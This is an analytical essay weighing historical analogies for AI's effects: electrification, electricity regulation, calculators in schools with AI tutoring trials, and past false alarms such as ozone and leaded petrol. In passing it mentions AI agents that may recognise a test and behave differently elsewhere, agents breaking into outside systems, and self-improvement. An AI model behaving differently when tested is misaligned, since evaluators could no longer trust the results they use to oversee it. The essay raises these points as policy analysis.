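The most important cause of the delay was that the old factories still worked. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to this, because replacing a serviceable building full of shafts didn't pay. Many early users of group drive in Devine's account had just built new plants. Office work has no close counterpart to an old factory. The nearest is probably a bank's old software and the procedures built around it, which are expensive to replace but don't require a new building. The parallel is closer in hospitals and on farms and building sites, where AI needs machines or new premises to do much of the work.

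Wiring and supply also slowed factories' switch to electricity. In the first decade of the twentieth century, manufacturers generated 60% to 70% of the power for their own motors. The real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, but by an average of 10% a year between 1912 and 1920, once large power stations and long transmission lines were working. Most firms that might use AI, by contrast, already have computers and an internet connection. AI still needs data centres and the power to run them, but AI and cloud companies build the data centres, so their customers don't have to.

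Factories also needed capital to electrify. Unit drive often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which uses North Carolina records from 1905 to 1926, found that firms that electrified raised their output and productivity compared with those that didn't. It links the delays to the development of transmission and of financial markets. Customers of AI products, by contrast, can pay by the month and cancel if the product isn't useful.

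The comparison works best for skills and organisation. Factory owners needed years of trial and error to find out what motors were good for, and some engineers still defended group drive in 1926. A company using AI has to decide who checks the output, who is responsible for mistakes and which jobs to rearrange. Although anyone can type a question to a chatbot, noticing a wrong answer requires knowledge of the subject.

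Two of the four causes are therefore mostly problems for the companies that supply AI, and old buildings are less of a problem in offices than they were in factories. These are reasons to expect the delay in office work to be shorter than forty years, though not negligible.

### Why the forty years are a poor timetable

In 1990 David used the electric motor to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much, and he argued that it was too early to be disappointed. He was not making a forecast. He later found that small motors' share of factories' mechanical power had grown by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, while computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment had grown by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997. But he warned against using this match for prediction, since such matches are usually coincidences. He wrote that the history didn't show that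 computers would cause a surge in productivity, let alone when.

His other work with Gavin Wright gives a further reason for caution. They credit the surge of the 1920s both to electrification and to labour market changes that had largely separate causes. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to use labour well, and they could hire from a growing number of high school graduates.

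A rough calculation supports this. Manufacturing productivity rose by about 76% in the decade. If every factory in the country had switched from shafts to motors in those ten years and gained Crocker's 30%, the switch would explain less than half of the rise, although Crocker was writing in 1901 and later factory layouts may have gained more. So the forty-year delay depended partly on events unrelated to motors, and a different immigration policy might have changed it.

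Other countries didn't take as long. Britain lagged behind in large power stations, but Parliament set up a Central Electricity Board in 1926, and Britain had built most of a national grid by 1933. By the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as much as American ones did. David and Wright argue that Britain caught up quickly because a follower can copy a finished system without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. The same could happen between companies if a few work out how to organise an insurance office around AI and the rest copy them.

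Forty years is not typical of other technologies either. The IMF's magazine (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised productivity growth in Britain only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. The delays seem to be getting shorter, which would suggest a delay of around 15 years for AI. But this pattern depends on counting from the microprocessor, because the delay was about fifty years from the first electronic computers of the 1940s.

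### Objections and replies

One objection is that software spreads over existing networks, so a company can give a new model to millions of people overnight. Narayanan replies that adoption still happens at human speed. He estimates a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, based on the small share of working hours in which Americans used generative AI in 2024. This in effect assumes that each hour of use saves 15 minutes.

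But a low starting figure doesn't show that growth will be slow. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly among both consumers and firms, though most firms still used AI very little or not at all. Most of the paper's analysis dates from June. These findings could fit either an early stage of fast diffusion or a long wait before AI is widely used.

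Some industries also adopt a technology much faster than the average. In 1889, electric motors supplied almost none of the power in American factories, but printing and publishing, where clean and steady power mattered most, used over a quarter of what they did supply. Programmers may be similarly early adopters of AI. If a trade changes within three years, the people in it benefit little from the national average taking thirty.

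Another objection is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI agent can write the software that connects old records to a new system and answer the staff's questions about how to use it, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. This seems right for the technical part of the work, but better computers didn't prevent slow adoption in the past. When critics pointed out to David that computers were getting cheaper much faster than electricity had, he answered that the pace depended on how hard it was to change everything else in production.

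AI's help also doesn't remove the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor stress. AI may find promising drugs faster, but companies still have to test them on patients, and it takes years to learn whether long-term use is harmful. A law that requires a doctor's signature still applies when the software improves. But some of these limits can change. A hospital can hire more people to review AI's work, or decide that the review isn't worth the money. Competition pushes firms to skip the review, and a new firm can start without the old procedures, much as the new mills of the 1890s started without long shafts.

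The strongest objection is that some harms don't require wide adoption. One group with one capable model might be enough to attempt an attack with a pathogen, even if most offices never use AI. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were still being tested, and self-improvement depends on adoption only inside the AI companies. Premise 1 is false for harms like these, so the slow change in factories isn't evidence that there will be time to prepare for them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay may be popular mainly because people want it to be true. That wouldn't make it false, but readers who find it comforting should check which risks it covers.

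Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to catastrophic risks is resilience, making society better able to withstand shocks from any source. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because they think any shock would then come more suddenly. Resilience may be good policy, but it doesn't repair the argument that slow adoption limits the risk, because defences have to be adopted too. If hospitals, water companies and local governments change slowly, their new defences will arrive slowly, while an attacker needs to reorganise very little.

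### The position in November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan have since restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They describe AI as a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still hold that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. They also announce a research organisation called STABL, which will study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects.

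Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. The first, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, expects superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. The second treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think the second group is good at finding bottlenecks but stops too soon. If clinical trials delay new medicines, for instance, it should go on to ask whether trials can safely become faster.

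Slow change therefore looks like less of a safeguard than it did in 2025. The original essay said that keeping control of AI did not require drastic policy interventions. The new one says that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", and none of its four main theses gives a number of years. If institutions remove bottlenecks to get AI's benefits sooner, they will also have less time to prepare for its harms. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to making the status quo a goal in itself.

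They also take self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones, and METR's measurements show a similar gap. Redesigning a company is an open-ended task, so this supports their doubts about how far AI can speed up its own adoption. But the evidence is about current models, and a limit that depends on what models can't yet do is much less secure than one set by law or human biology.

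### What productivity figures show so far

AI's effect on the American economy is still small. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Building them has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom has raised GDP by about 0.6%.

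These numbers measure spending, not the usefulness of AI. They would be much the same if nobody had yet found a good use for the data centres, just as the cost of building a power station depends little on what factories do with the electricity. Furman thinks a small productivity gain is beginning, but calls the signs "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of the estimate. Carollo and colleagues also find a small effect so far. They think most of the recent rise in American productivity growth comes from causes that were at work before generative AI spread.

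This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, but it would also fit a much faster one. David showed that a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most only after it is more than halfway through its spread. Suppose a new method makes a firm 25% more productive. If the share of firms using it rises from 1% to 5% in a year, average productivity goes up by about 1%. If it rises from 40% to 60%, the gain is about 4.5%. An economist looking at American factories in 1899, when electric motors supplied about 5% of their power, would have found little effect and could not have used that finding to tell whether the surge was five years away or twenty.

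Official statistics may also understate the early gains. When a company spends a year retraining its staff and changing its procedures, the accounts record the cost but don't count the new know-how as output. Measured productivity can then fall while the company is making a good investment. David thought this was part of the explanation for computers, but doubted it was the whole explanation. This is only a possibility for AI, since a year spent on a useless product would look the same in the figures.

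A better test of the slow-change forecast would be how long individual firms take to reorganise. The parallel with factories will look strong if most firms that began using AI seriously in 2024 still work in the old way in 2030, and weak if new firms built around AI have taken their customers by then.

### How governments and insurers regulated electricity

Comparing AI to electricity can also sound like a reason not to regulate AI, since few people now regret electric light. In 2024 Ng opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and compared AI to an electric motor. He wrote that a motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that lawmakers should regulate such applications rather than the motor.

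Electricity was one of the most heavily regulated technologies of its time, and the rules began early. Arc lamps and badly insulated wires caused fires, and by early 1882, months before Edison's New York station opened, the city's fire insurers had issued rules for electric lighting. In October 1889 a repairman, John Feeks, died among the overhead wires in Manhattan in front of a lunchtime crowd, after touching a low-voltage line that had come into contact with a power line elsewhere. City crews then began cutting down dangerous wires, which an 1884 state law had already required companies to bury.

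Some of the proposed rules would have been a mistake. Edison, whose company sold direct current, said in 1889 that he would like to prohibit his competitors' alternating current entirely. If lawmakers had agreed, they would have banned the system that later carried cheap power over long distances to factories. This is a good precedent for people who suspect AI companies of using safety to hold back their rivals.

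Insurers took a more useful approach. They sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, and a year later he set up a testing laboratory with their support. It became Underwriters Laboratories, which still tests electrical products. In 1897, insurers, engineers and electrical companies agreed on a single National Electrical Code to replace several rival sets of wiring rules, and cities and states later wrote it into law. Insurers also charged many manufacturers lower premiums after they installed group drive, because their walls and floors no longer needed belt holes that could let a fire spread.

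The next set of rules dealt with monopoly. It is wasteful for two companies to run wires down the same street, so one supplier tends to win and can then overcharge. New York and Wisconsin created state commissions in 1907 to control electric companies' prices and service, and most other states had followed by 1920. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, had asked for state regulation in 1898 because he expected it to protect his business from competitors and city politicians.

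State commissions had trouble controlling holding companies, which owned electric companies in many states through layers of other firms. By 1932 eight of these groups controlled almost three-quarters of the private industry. Insull's collapsed that year and wiped out the savings of many small investors. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which stayed in force for seventy years. It forced the groups to register with the federal government and broke up most of those that didn't form a connected regional system.

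Regulation did not stop electricity from spreading. Electric motors grew from about 5% of factory power to nearly 80% while the National Electrical Code was in force, and they grew fastest after states had begun to regulate prices. David and Wright count the move from city to state control as one of the changes that helped, because it let companies build regional networks. But a British law of 1882 that let local authorities buy out an electric company after 21 years discouraged investors so much that Parliament doubled the period in 1888.

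The history contradicts Ng's motor argument in one important respect. Underwriters Laboratories tested wires, switches and motors before anyone knew where they would be installed, because a faulty component is dangerous almost anywhere. An AI model is a similar component, since many companies build products on the same model and a flaw in it reaches all of those products. This supports testing the model as well as regulating its uses.

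The price controls are harder to apply to AI. Electricity prices were controlled because customers couldn't choose another set of wires, whereas a company can usually switch from one AI model to another. Insurance is a partial match. Electrical fires were common and each did limited damage, so insurers could learn from their losses which wiring was safe and set their prices accordingly. Insurers could do the same for chatbots that give customers wrong refunds, but they have no record of losses from an AI catastrophe and couldn't pay for a very large one.

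AI agents are also harder to test than electrical equipment. An engineer can overload a cable in a laboratory and expect the same type of cable to fail at about the same load inside a wall. An AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere, so a laboratory for AI would need ways to check agents after release as well as before.

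## Calculators and the case that people adapt

People who expect AI to do little lasting damage to human skills often compare it to the pocket calculator. The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American university admission test, recalls a "Great Calculator Panic" to put fears about ChatGPT in proportion. With its steps written out, the argument runs:

1. When cheap calculators appeared in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would stop learning arithmetic.
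2. Schools adapted, and the fears turned out to be mistaken.
3. AI does for writing and reasoning what calculators did for arithmetic.
4. So schools will adapt to AI too, and people will not lose skills that matter.

The second premise can mean that students kept their skills, or that they lost some and it didn't matter. Sam Altman seemed to have the latter meaning in mind at Harvard in May 2024. The Harvard Gazette's *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper?* (2024) reports that he called the reaction to calculators overblown and made fun of the idea that mathematical education ends once nobody works out a sine by hand. Few people would miss that skill. Experiments can test whether students keep a skill, but deciding whether it matters requires a value judgement, and people will find it much harder to agree on how much writing an argument matters than on how much working out sines does.

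### "A calculator for words"

The phrase "calculator for words" goes back at least to April 2023, when the programmer Simon Willison used it to explain what chatbots are good for. In *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (Willison, 2023), he warned people not to treat chatbots as search engines, and he made no forecast about schools.

Altman had compared AI to calculators a few months earlier, when New York, Seattle and other school districts were banning ChatGPT. According to Relevant Magazine, he said that people had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested in maths class, but he conceded that AI was "a more extreme version of that". In June 2023 he told students in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words". The Japan Times (2023) reports that he also expected teaching and assessment to change, and thought take-home essays would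 probably never be the same. Business Today's *AI can help kids achieve more but overreliance may hurt learning* (2026) reports that by February 2026 he was acknowledging that some students misuse AI and insisting that schools still teach children to think.

Altman's version is more careful than the slogan because he says schools will cope by changing what they teach and test.

Anthony Bucci, whom Willison quotes on his blog, objects to the comparison itself. A calculator has a defined set of uses and responds to each key as its user expects, whereas people can use a chatbot in any number of ways that nobody specified.

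### How schools dealt with calculators

The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM), the main organisation of American maths teachers, supported calculators from early on. In September 1974 its board recommended using them in class to reinforce learning and motivate students, in a statement reprinted in *Minicalculators in our Schools 1975* (1976). A year later, according to Hack Education (2015), a national advisory committee proposed letting students use them for all class work and exams from eighth grade, at about age 13. NCTM's *A Position Statement on Calculators in the Classroom* (1979) added that students would still need to learn to compute. Its *Agenda for Action* (1980) called on schools to take full advantage of calculators at all grade levels.

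Children got calculators much faster than schools adopted them. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) cites a national assessment in which 75% of 9-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or could use one. Yet in 1986 few maths teachers in Kansas regularly taught with them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *25 years ago* (2011).

That April, the textbook author John Saxon led a protest outside NCTM's annual meeting. Mathematical Mysteries' *History* describes signs reading "TURN OFF UNTIL UPPER GRADES" and warnings about "calcuholics". The video *Math Teachers Stage a Calculated Protest Over Calculator Use in Elementary Classrooms* reports about 20 protesters, a small number for a panic. They wanted children to learn arithmetic by hand first and weren't asking for a ban. Much of the wider dispute was also about the age at which children should start using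 calculators.

Besides the protesters, several heads of state school systems had deep reservations when NCTM asked the state heads to endorse calculators for all students in classes and exams, as Mathis (1988) reported in *Using Calculators in Math Courses Doesn't Add Up, Some Chiefs Say*. NCTM was still under attack in 2005, when it issued a statement stressing a balance between calculators and pencil and paper, according to Cavanagh (2005) in *NCTM Elaborates on Position on the Use of Calculators in Classrooms*.

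Exam rules have gone back and forth too. The SAT allowed calculators from 1994, added a section without them in 2016, and dropped that section when the test went digital. Since 2014, England has barred calculators from the national maths tests that children take at about age 11. So schools adapted by making rules about age, task and exam, and they are still revising those rules fifty years later.

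### What the research on calculators found

Researchers began comparing classes with and without calculators in the 1970s. An early review of 34 studies found that calculators helped with computation, especially when students could also use them in the test. But it found little benefit for understanding, and many of the studies were poorly designed. The mathematics educator Marilyn Suydam later counted 43 comparisons in which the calculator group scored higher and only 5 in which the group without calculators did.

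The best-known result comes from a 1986 meta-analysis by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, which statistically pooled 79 research reports. Average students who used calculators alongside traditional teaching ended up better at basic pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except grade 4 (about age 9 or 10), where sustained use appeared to hold those skills back. Calculator users also had a better attitude to mathematics and more confidence in it.

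In 2003 Aimee Ellington pooled 54 studies, most of them more recent. Students' computation and problem solving improved when calculators were part of both teaching and testing. When students were tested without calculators, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder their skills. The two meta-analyses are less independent than they look, since Dessart supervised the dissertation behind Ellington's article and Ellington modelled her methods on Hembree's (Ellington, 2000, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*). But the later studies were largely new evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

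These findings support the stronger version of the second premise, that students kept their skills. But the students in Hembree and Dessart's main result were still having ordinary arithmetic lessons, so the research doesn't show what would have happened if schools had handed out calculators and stopped teaching long division. The grade 4 result also suggests that Saxon's protesters had a point about young children.

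### Which features made adaptation easy

Schools adapted to calculators mainly because a calculator does only one kind of task. It multiplies, but the student has to work out which numbers to multiply and why. Schools could therefore cut back on long division and keep setting problems that made students think. A chatbot can read the problem, choose a method, carry it out and explain it in the student's own style, which leaves no obvious part for the student to do.

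Calculators also give the same right answer every time, so an exam board can allow them without favouring anyone, and people who have forgotten long division lose very little. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days and is sometimes wrong, so its users need enough skill to notice its mistakes. If relying on it weakens that skill, they become worse at checking it, a problem that calculators did not pose to the same degree.

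A calculator does nothing until someone uses it. This mattered less in the classroom when the comparison was with ordinary chatbots, which also wait for a question. It matters more with AI agents, because a student can ask one to log in to an online course and work through the quizzes, and doesn't even have to read the questions.

Teachers could also see a calculator and take it away, but only in class. Hack Education notes that students were going to use calculators for homework whatever the school's policy was. Supervised exams are therefore the part of the old solution that works best for AI. Essays and coursework are a bigger problem than arithmetic homework was, because in many subjects students learn to think by doing them and teachers use them to grade students.

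### Trials of AI in learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the most cited randomised trial of AI in education. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without help. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints and withheld answers.

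| Group | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about the same |

Most GPT Base users just asked for the answer. Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the program got it right only 51% of the time. GPT Base users still felt they had learned as much as the other students. The trial can't fully explain why GPT Tutor was safer, because the researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions. The trial covered one school and measured learning only over a short period. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students could still copy the answers.

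Trials reported in 2026 had mixed results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Gemini in two maths lessons a week for eight weeks. Teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs, and Gemini mostly asked guiding questions. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google was testing its own product, though an outside firm designed and ran the tests.

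Stronger students gained more, with the benefit growing by about 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of initial skill. If the relationship is linear, students about 1.3 standard deviations below average gained nothing. Teachers in the Gemini classrooms also changed how they ran their lessons, so the trial tested AI together with those changes, not AI alone.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, followed students in remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Within each school they randomly chose one or two grades to practise on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI. The median student sent the tutor no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical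 question or a step of reasoning. Because students used the tutor so little, the trial is better evidence of whether they will ask for help than of what AI help does to their skills.

The most worrying result comes from a University of Maryland study by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors, and gave a random half of the instructors an AI assistant for their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. Across all courses they were 0.29 lower, a difference that was only marginally significant.

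The assistant itself seems unlikely to have caused this drop in grades. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of the students who had access used it, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. If the whole effect came from that 15%, their grades must have fallen by nearly two standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), roughly from the middle of the class to the bottom 3%. Chance differences among 30 instructors seem more likely to explain much of the gap. Whatever the cause, the trial is weak evidence about AI tutoring, because only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer.

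Other experiments are mixed as well:

- In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors had designed for their own courses raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly in supervised exams on paper.
- In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with early access to AI did better on homework, but no better on a midterm exam without it.
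- Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Those with ordinary, unrestricted AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests without it, and the gain was still there a week later.

The last result shows that unrestricted AI does not always harm learning. A plausible explanation is that the essay writers used AI to understand something new, while many of the Turkish students used it to avoid the exercises. Much of the comparison with calculators therefore holds, since the calculator research also found that the effect depended on how and when students used the device.

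Evidence on AI will be harder to accumulate, though. A calculator did the same sums in 1986 as in 1976, so ten years of research covered roughly the same tool. Google released a new Gemini model during the nine weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, and the students finished on a different system from the one they started with.

### People who already have the skill

Calculators also give little guidance on whether experts lose skills, since the meta-analyses studied children who were still learning. The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot these growths. The doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations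 they did without AI in the three months after.

The doctors may have lost some skill, but nobody assigned patients at random, and those examined later may have had fewer growths to find. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the average number of growths found per examination didn't fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. It treats the study as contested early evidence, which seems right.

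Even if experts keep their skills, the next generation may not acquire them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use mostly show people applying abilities they already have. A company's output could rise for years because its senior staff can correct the AI's mistakes, and the company might discover only when they retire that nobody else has the skills to replace them. Schools noticed problems with calculators sooner because they tested children every year, but few employers test their staff without AI.

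The calculator case suggests that people can use a powerful aid and keep the underlying skills if someone decides which skills matter, makes learners practise them unaided, and tests whether they have them. It is not evidence that people will keep those skills without this effort.

### Risks that calculators never posed

The comparison has no bearing on misalignment or large-scale misuse. A calculator could not pursue aims of its own or help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody in 1975 feared that it would. Schools therefore never had to solve those problems, and their success in teaching arithmetic is no evidence that anyone can solve them.

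The way schools adapted also depended on who bore the harm. A child who relied too much on a calculator mainly hurt their own education, and a teacher who noticed could set more practice the next year. An AI-assisted attack harms other people, who may never have used AI and can't avoid the attack by learning to use it well. Classroom rules also worked because students wanted grades from the people who made the rules, and governments have no such leverage over anonymous attackers or people using stolen models.

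## The argument that earlier alarms were false

Some people argue that new inventions have always been feared and the fears came to nothing, so fears about AI will probably come to nothing too. This argument is more general than comparing AI to a single technology, such as the printing press or the calculator. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, says that any new technology brings an "overblown existential panic". His example is the first electronic computers, which 1940s newspapers said might reduce people to "degenerate serfs". Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues from history that technology makes lives better, not worse.

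The economist John Cochrane told a Cato Institute podcast that it is useful to remember "how the last 500 technical innovations have gone". He grouped the worry about AI with earlier ones about overpopulation, resources running out, nuclear power and the climate. Together these statements suggest the following argument:

1. Every major new technology has made people fear grave harm.
2. Those fears were wrong.
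3. AI is another major new technology, and the fears about it are of the same kind.
4. So the fears about AI are probably wrong.
5. So governments should not regulate AI until it has caused specific harms.

Cochrane's essay on AI regulation, *AI, Society, and Democracy: Just Relax*, reaches the fifth step through a different argument. In passages quoted in chandsooran's *Cochrane's Law*, he argues that "nobody has ever foreseen the outcome" of a new technology, so regulators can't either, and that "there has always been time to learn" and correct mistakes. In the conclusion, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, he writes that "of course" AI is not perfectly safe, but he ends with "It's going to be great", the sort of forecast he says nobody can make. If he is right that outcomes are unpredictable, his case for waiting depends on there being time to learn.

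### What lists of panics leave out

The first premise is false, and the exceptions are not reassuring. In 1930 the American engineer Thomas Midgley introduced a new family of refrigerator gases, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by inhaling one and using it to blow out a candle. He wanted to show, correctly, that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Hardly anyone worried about CFCs for the next 44 years, although they were destroying the ozone layer.

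The second premise depends on which warnings people remember. Warnings that proved right rarely appear in lists of panics, because people now think of them as science. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, and more than 2,000 people a year there still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

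People can also mistake a warning that worked for a false one. Suppose that of 100 serious warnings, 50 are false, 25 are true but ignored, and 25 are true and heeded in time. No disaster follows 75 of them, but a third of those 75 are true.

Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell a false alarm from a warning that led people to prevent the harm. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs certainly prevented some failures. But countries that had done much less also had few serious problems, so the warning was probably partly right and partly exaggerated.

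The political scientist John Mueller has a better list of false alarms than most, because he quotes people who were confident and wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026) cites Hans Morgenthau, who declared in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. But Mueller also includes a British prime minister's prediction, after the First World War, that the next war would wipe out European civilization. It seems odd to count that prediction as a false alarm, because the next war killed tens of millions of Europeans, even though, as Mueller points out, armies hardly used chemical weapons in it.

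Mueller argues against the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Unlike Morgenthau's forecast, such a claim can be correct even if nothing happens. If ten unrelated warnings each correctly gave a 10% chance of disaster, there would still be a 35% chance that none occurred (0.9 to the tenth power).

Cochrane's list of passing scares includes climate catastrophe, but later in the same podcast he blames the decline of nuclear power for the fact that "we have a climate problem".

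### How governments acted on the ozone warning

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper arguing that CFCs released into the air drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields people from the radiation that causes skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, and manufacturers said the theory was unproven.

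Governments responded in stages:

- In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found that the theory was probably right.
- In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans. Other uses, such as refrigeration and foam, kept growing.
- In March 1985, 20 countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which promised research but no cuts.
- In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by around 40% in a decade. None of the models had predicted such a large loss.
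- In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would roughly halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century.
- Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in the rest.

The ozone layer is recovering, and a UN-backed assessment expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists modelled a world without the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals and found that two-thirds of the planet's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Someone who didn't know this history could easily mistake the ozone warnings for a false alarm, because the predicted epidemic of skin cancer never came.

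The case gives Cochrane some support. Most of the cuts came after the damage was visible, and they still came in time. Molina and Rowland also foresaw a chemical effect, whereas Cochrane is talking mainly about social and political consequences. But they foresaw it 11 years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and governments could act quickly in 1987 partly because scientists had been working on the problem since 1974. The harm also grew slowly enough that people could argue for 13 years and still limit it. METR's measure of AI capabilities is doubling every few months, so it would be risky to count on having that long again.

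### Leaded petrol and the time to learn

Midgley also developed leaded petrol, which stopped engines from knocking and went on sale in the United States in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, some after violent hallucinations, and public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925. The following January an expert committee found no good grounds for a ban but recommended further study. Sales resumed, and the industry paid for most of the research for the next four decades.

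The US government issued its first rules to reduce lead in petrol in 1973 and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022, the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood exposure to lead from petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

Regulators waited for experience of the harm from lead, which is close to what Cochrane recommends. Society survived the mistake and learned from it, but too late for people who had grown up breathing the fumes. Aircraft, his main example of learning by experience, were a much easier case. A crash is obvious, investigators can usually find the cause, and the next design can be safer. Lead did its damage gradually and to everyone, so for decades there was no comparison group for measuring the harm.

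Cochrane himself provides another counterexample. He thinks the Covid pandemic almost certainly came from an engineered virus and concludes that gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, "was the one needing regulating". The origin of the virus is still disputed. But if he is right, the world learned of the need for regulation through a pandemic that killed about 15 million people in its first two years, by the World Health Organization's estimate.

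### What fifty technologies without a catastrophe can show

A more careful version of the argument is based on how often technologies have caused disasters, not on how often people feared them. Suppose someone lists 50 major technologies, none of which has caused a global catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity. What does this record suggest about the risk from the next one?

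The usual way to estimate an event's chance from its past record is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the event has happened s times in n trials, its estimated chance of happening in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). If none of 50 technologies has caused a catastrophe, the estimated chance that the next one will is 1/52, or about 2%.

A clean record also limits how high the chance of catastrophe is likely to be. If each technology has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the probability that 50 in a row cause none is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%. If p were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of occurring, so the 95% upper bound on p is roughly 6%.

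Both calculations assume that every technology carries the same risk, whether it is a bicycle or an engineered virus. They also assume that the older technologies have finished doing harm, but nuclear weapons still exist. Laplace's rule also assumes that every value of p from 0 to 100% was equally likely before looking at the record. That implies a 50% chance that the first technology would be a catastrophe, which is surely far too high.

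The results also depend on the reference class, the set of past cases counted, and this choice matters more than the formula. With Cochrane's 500 innovations, Laplace's rule gives a 0.2% chance of global catastrophe. If only five past technologies were powerful enough to be comparable with AI, it gives 14%. Leaded petrol counts as a technology that went well, because the harm it did fell short of a global catastrophe.

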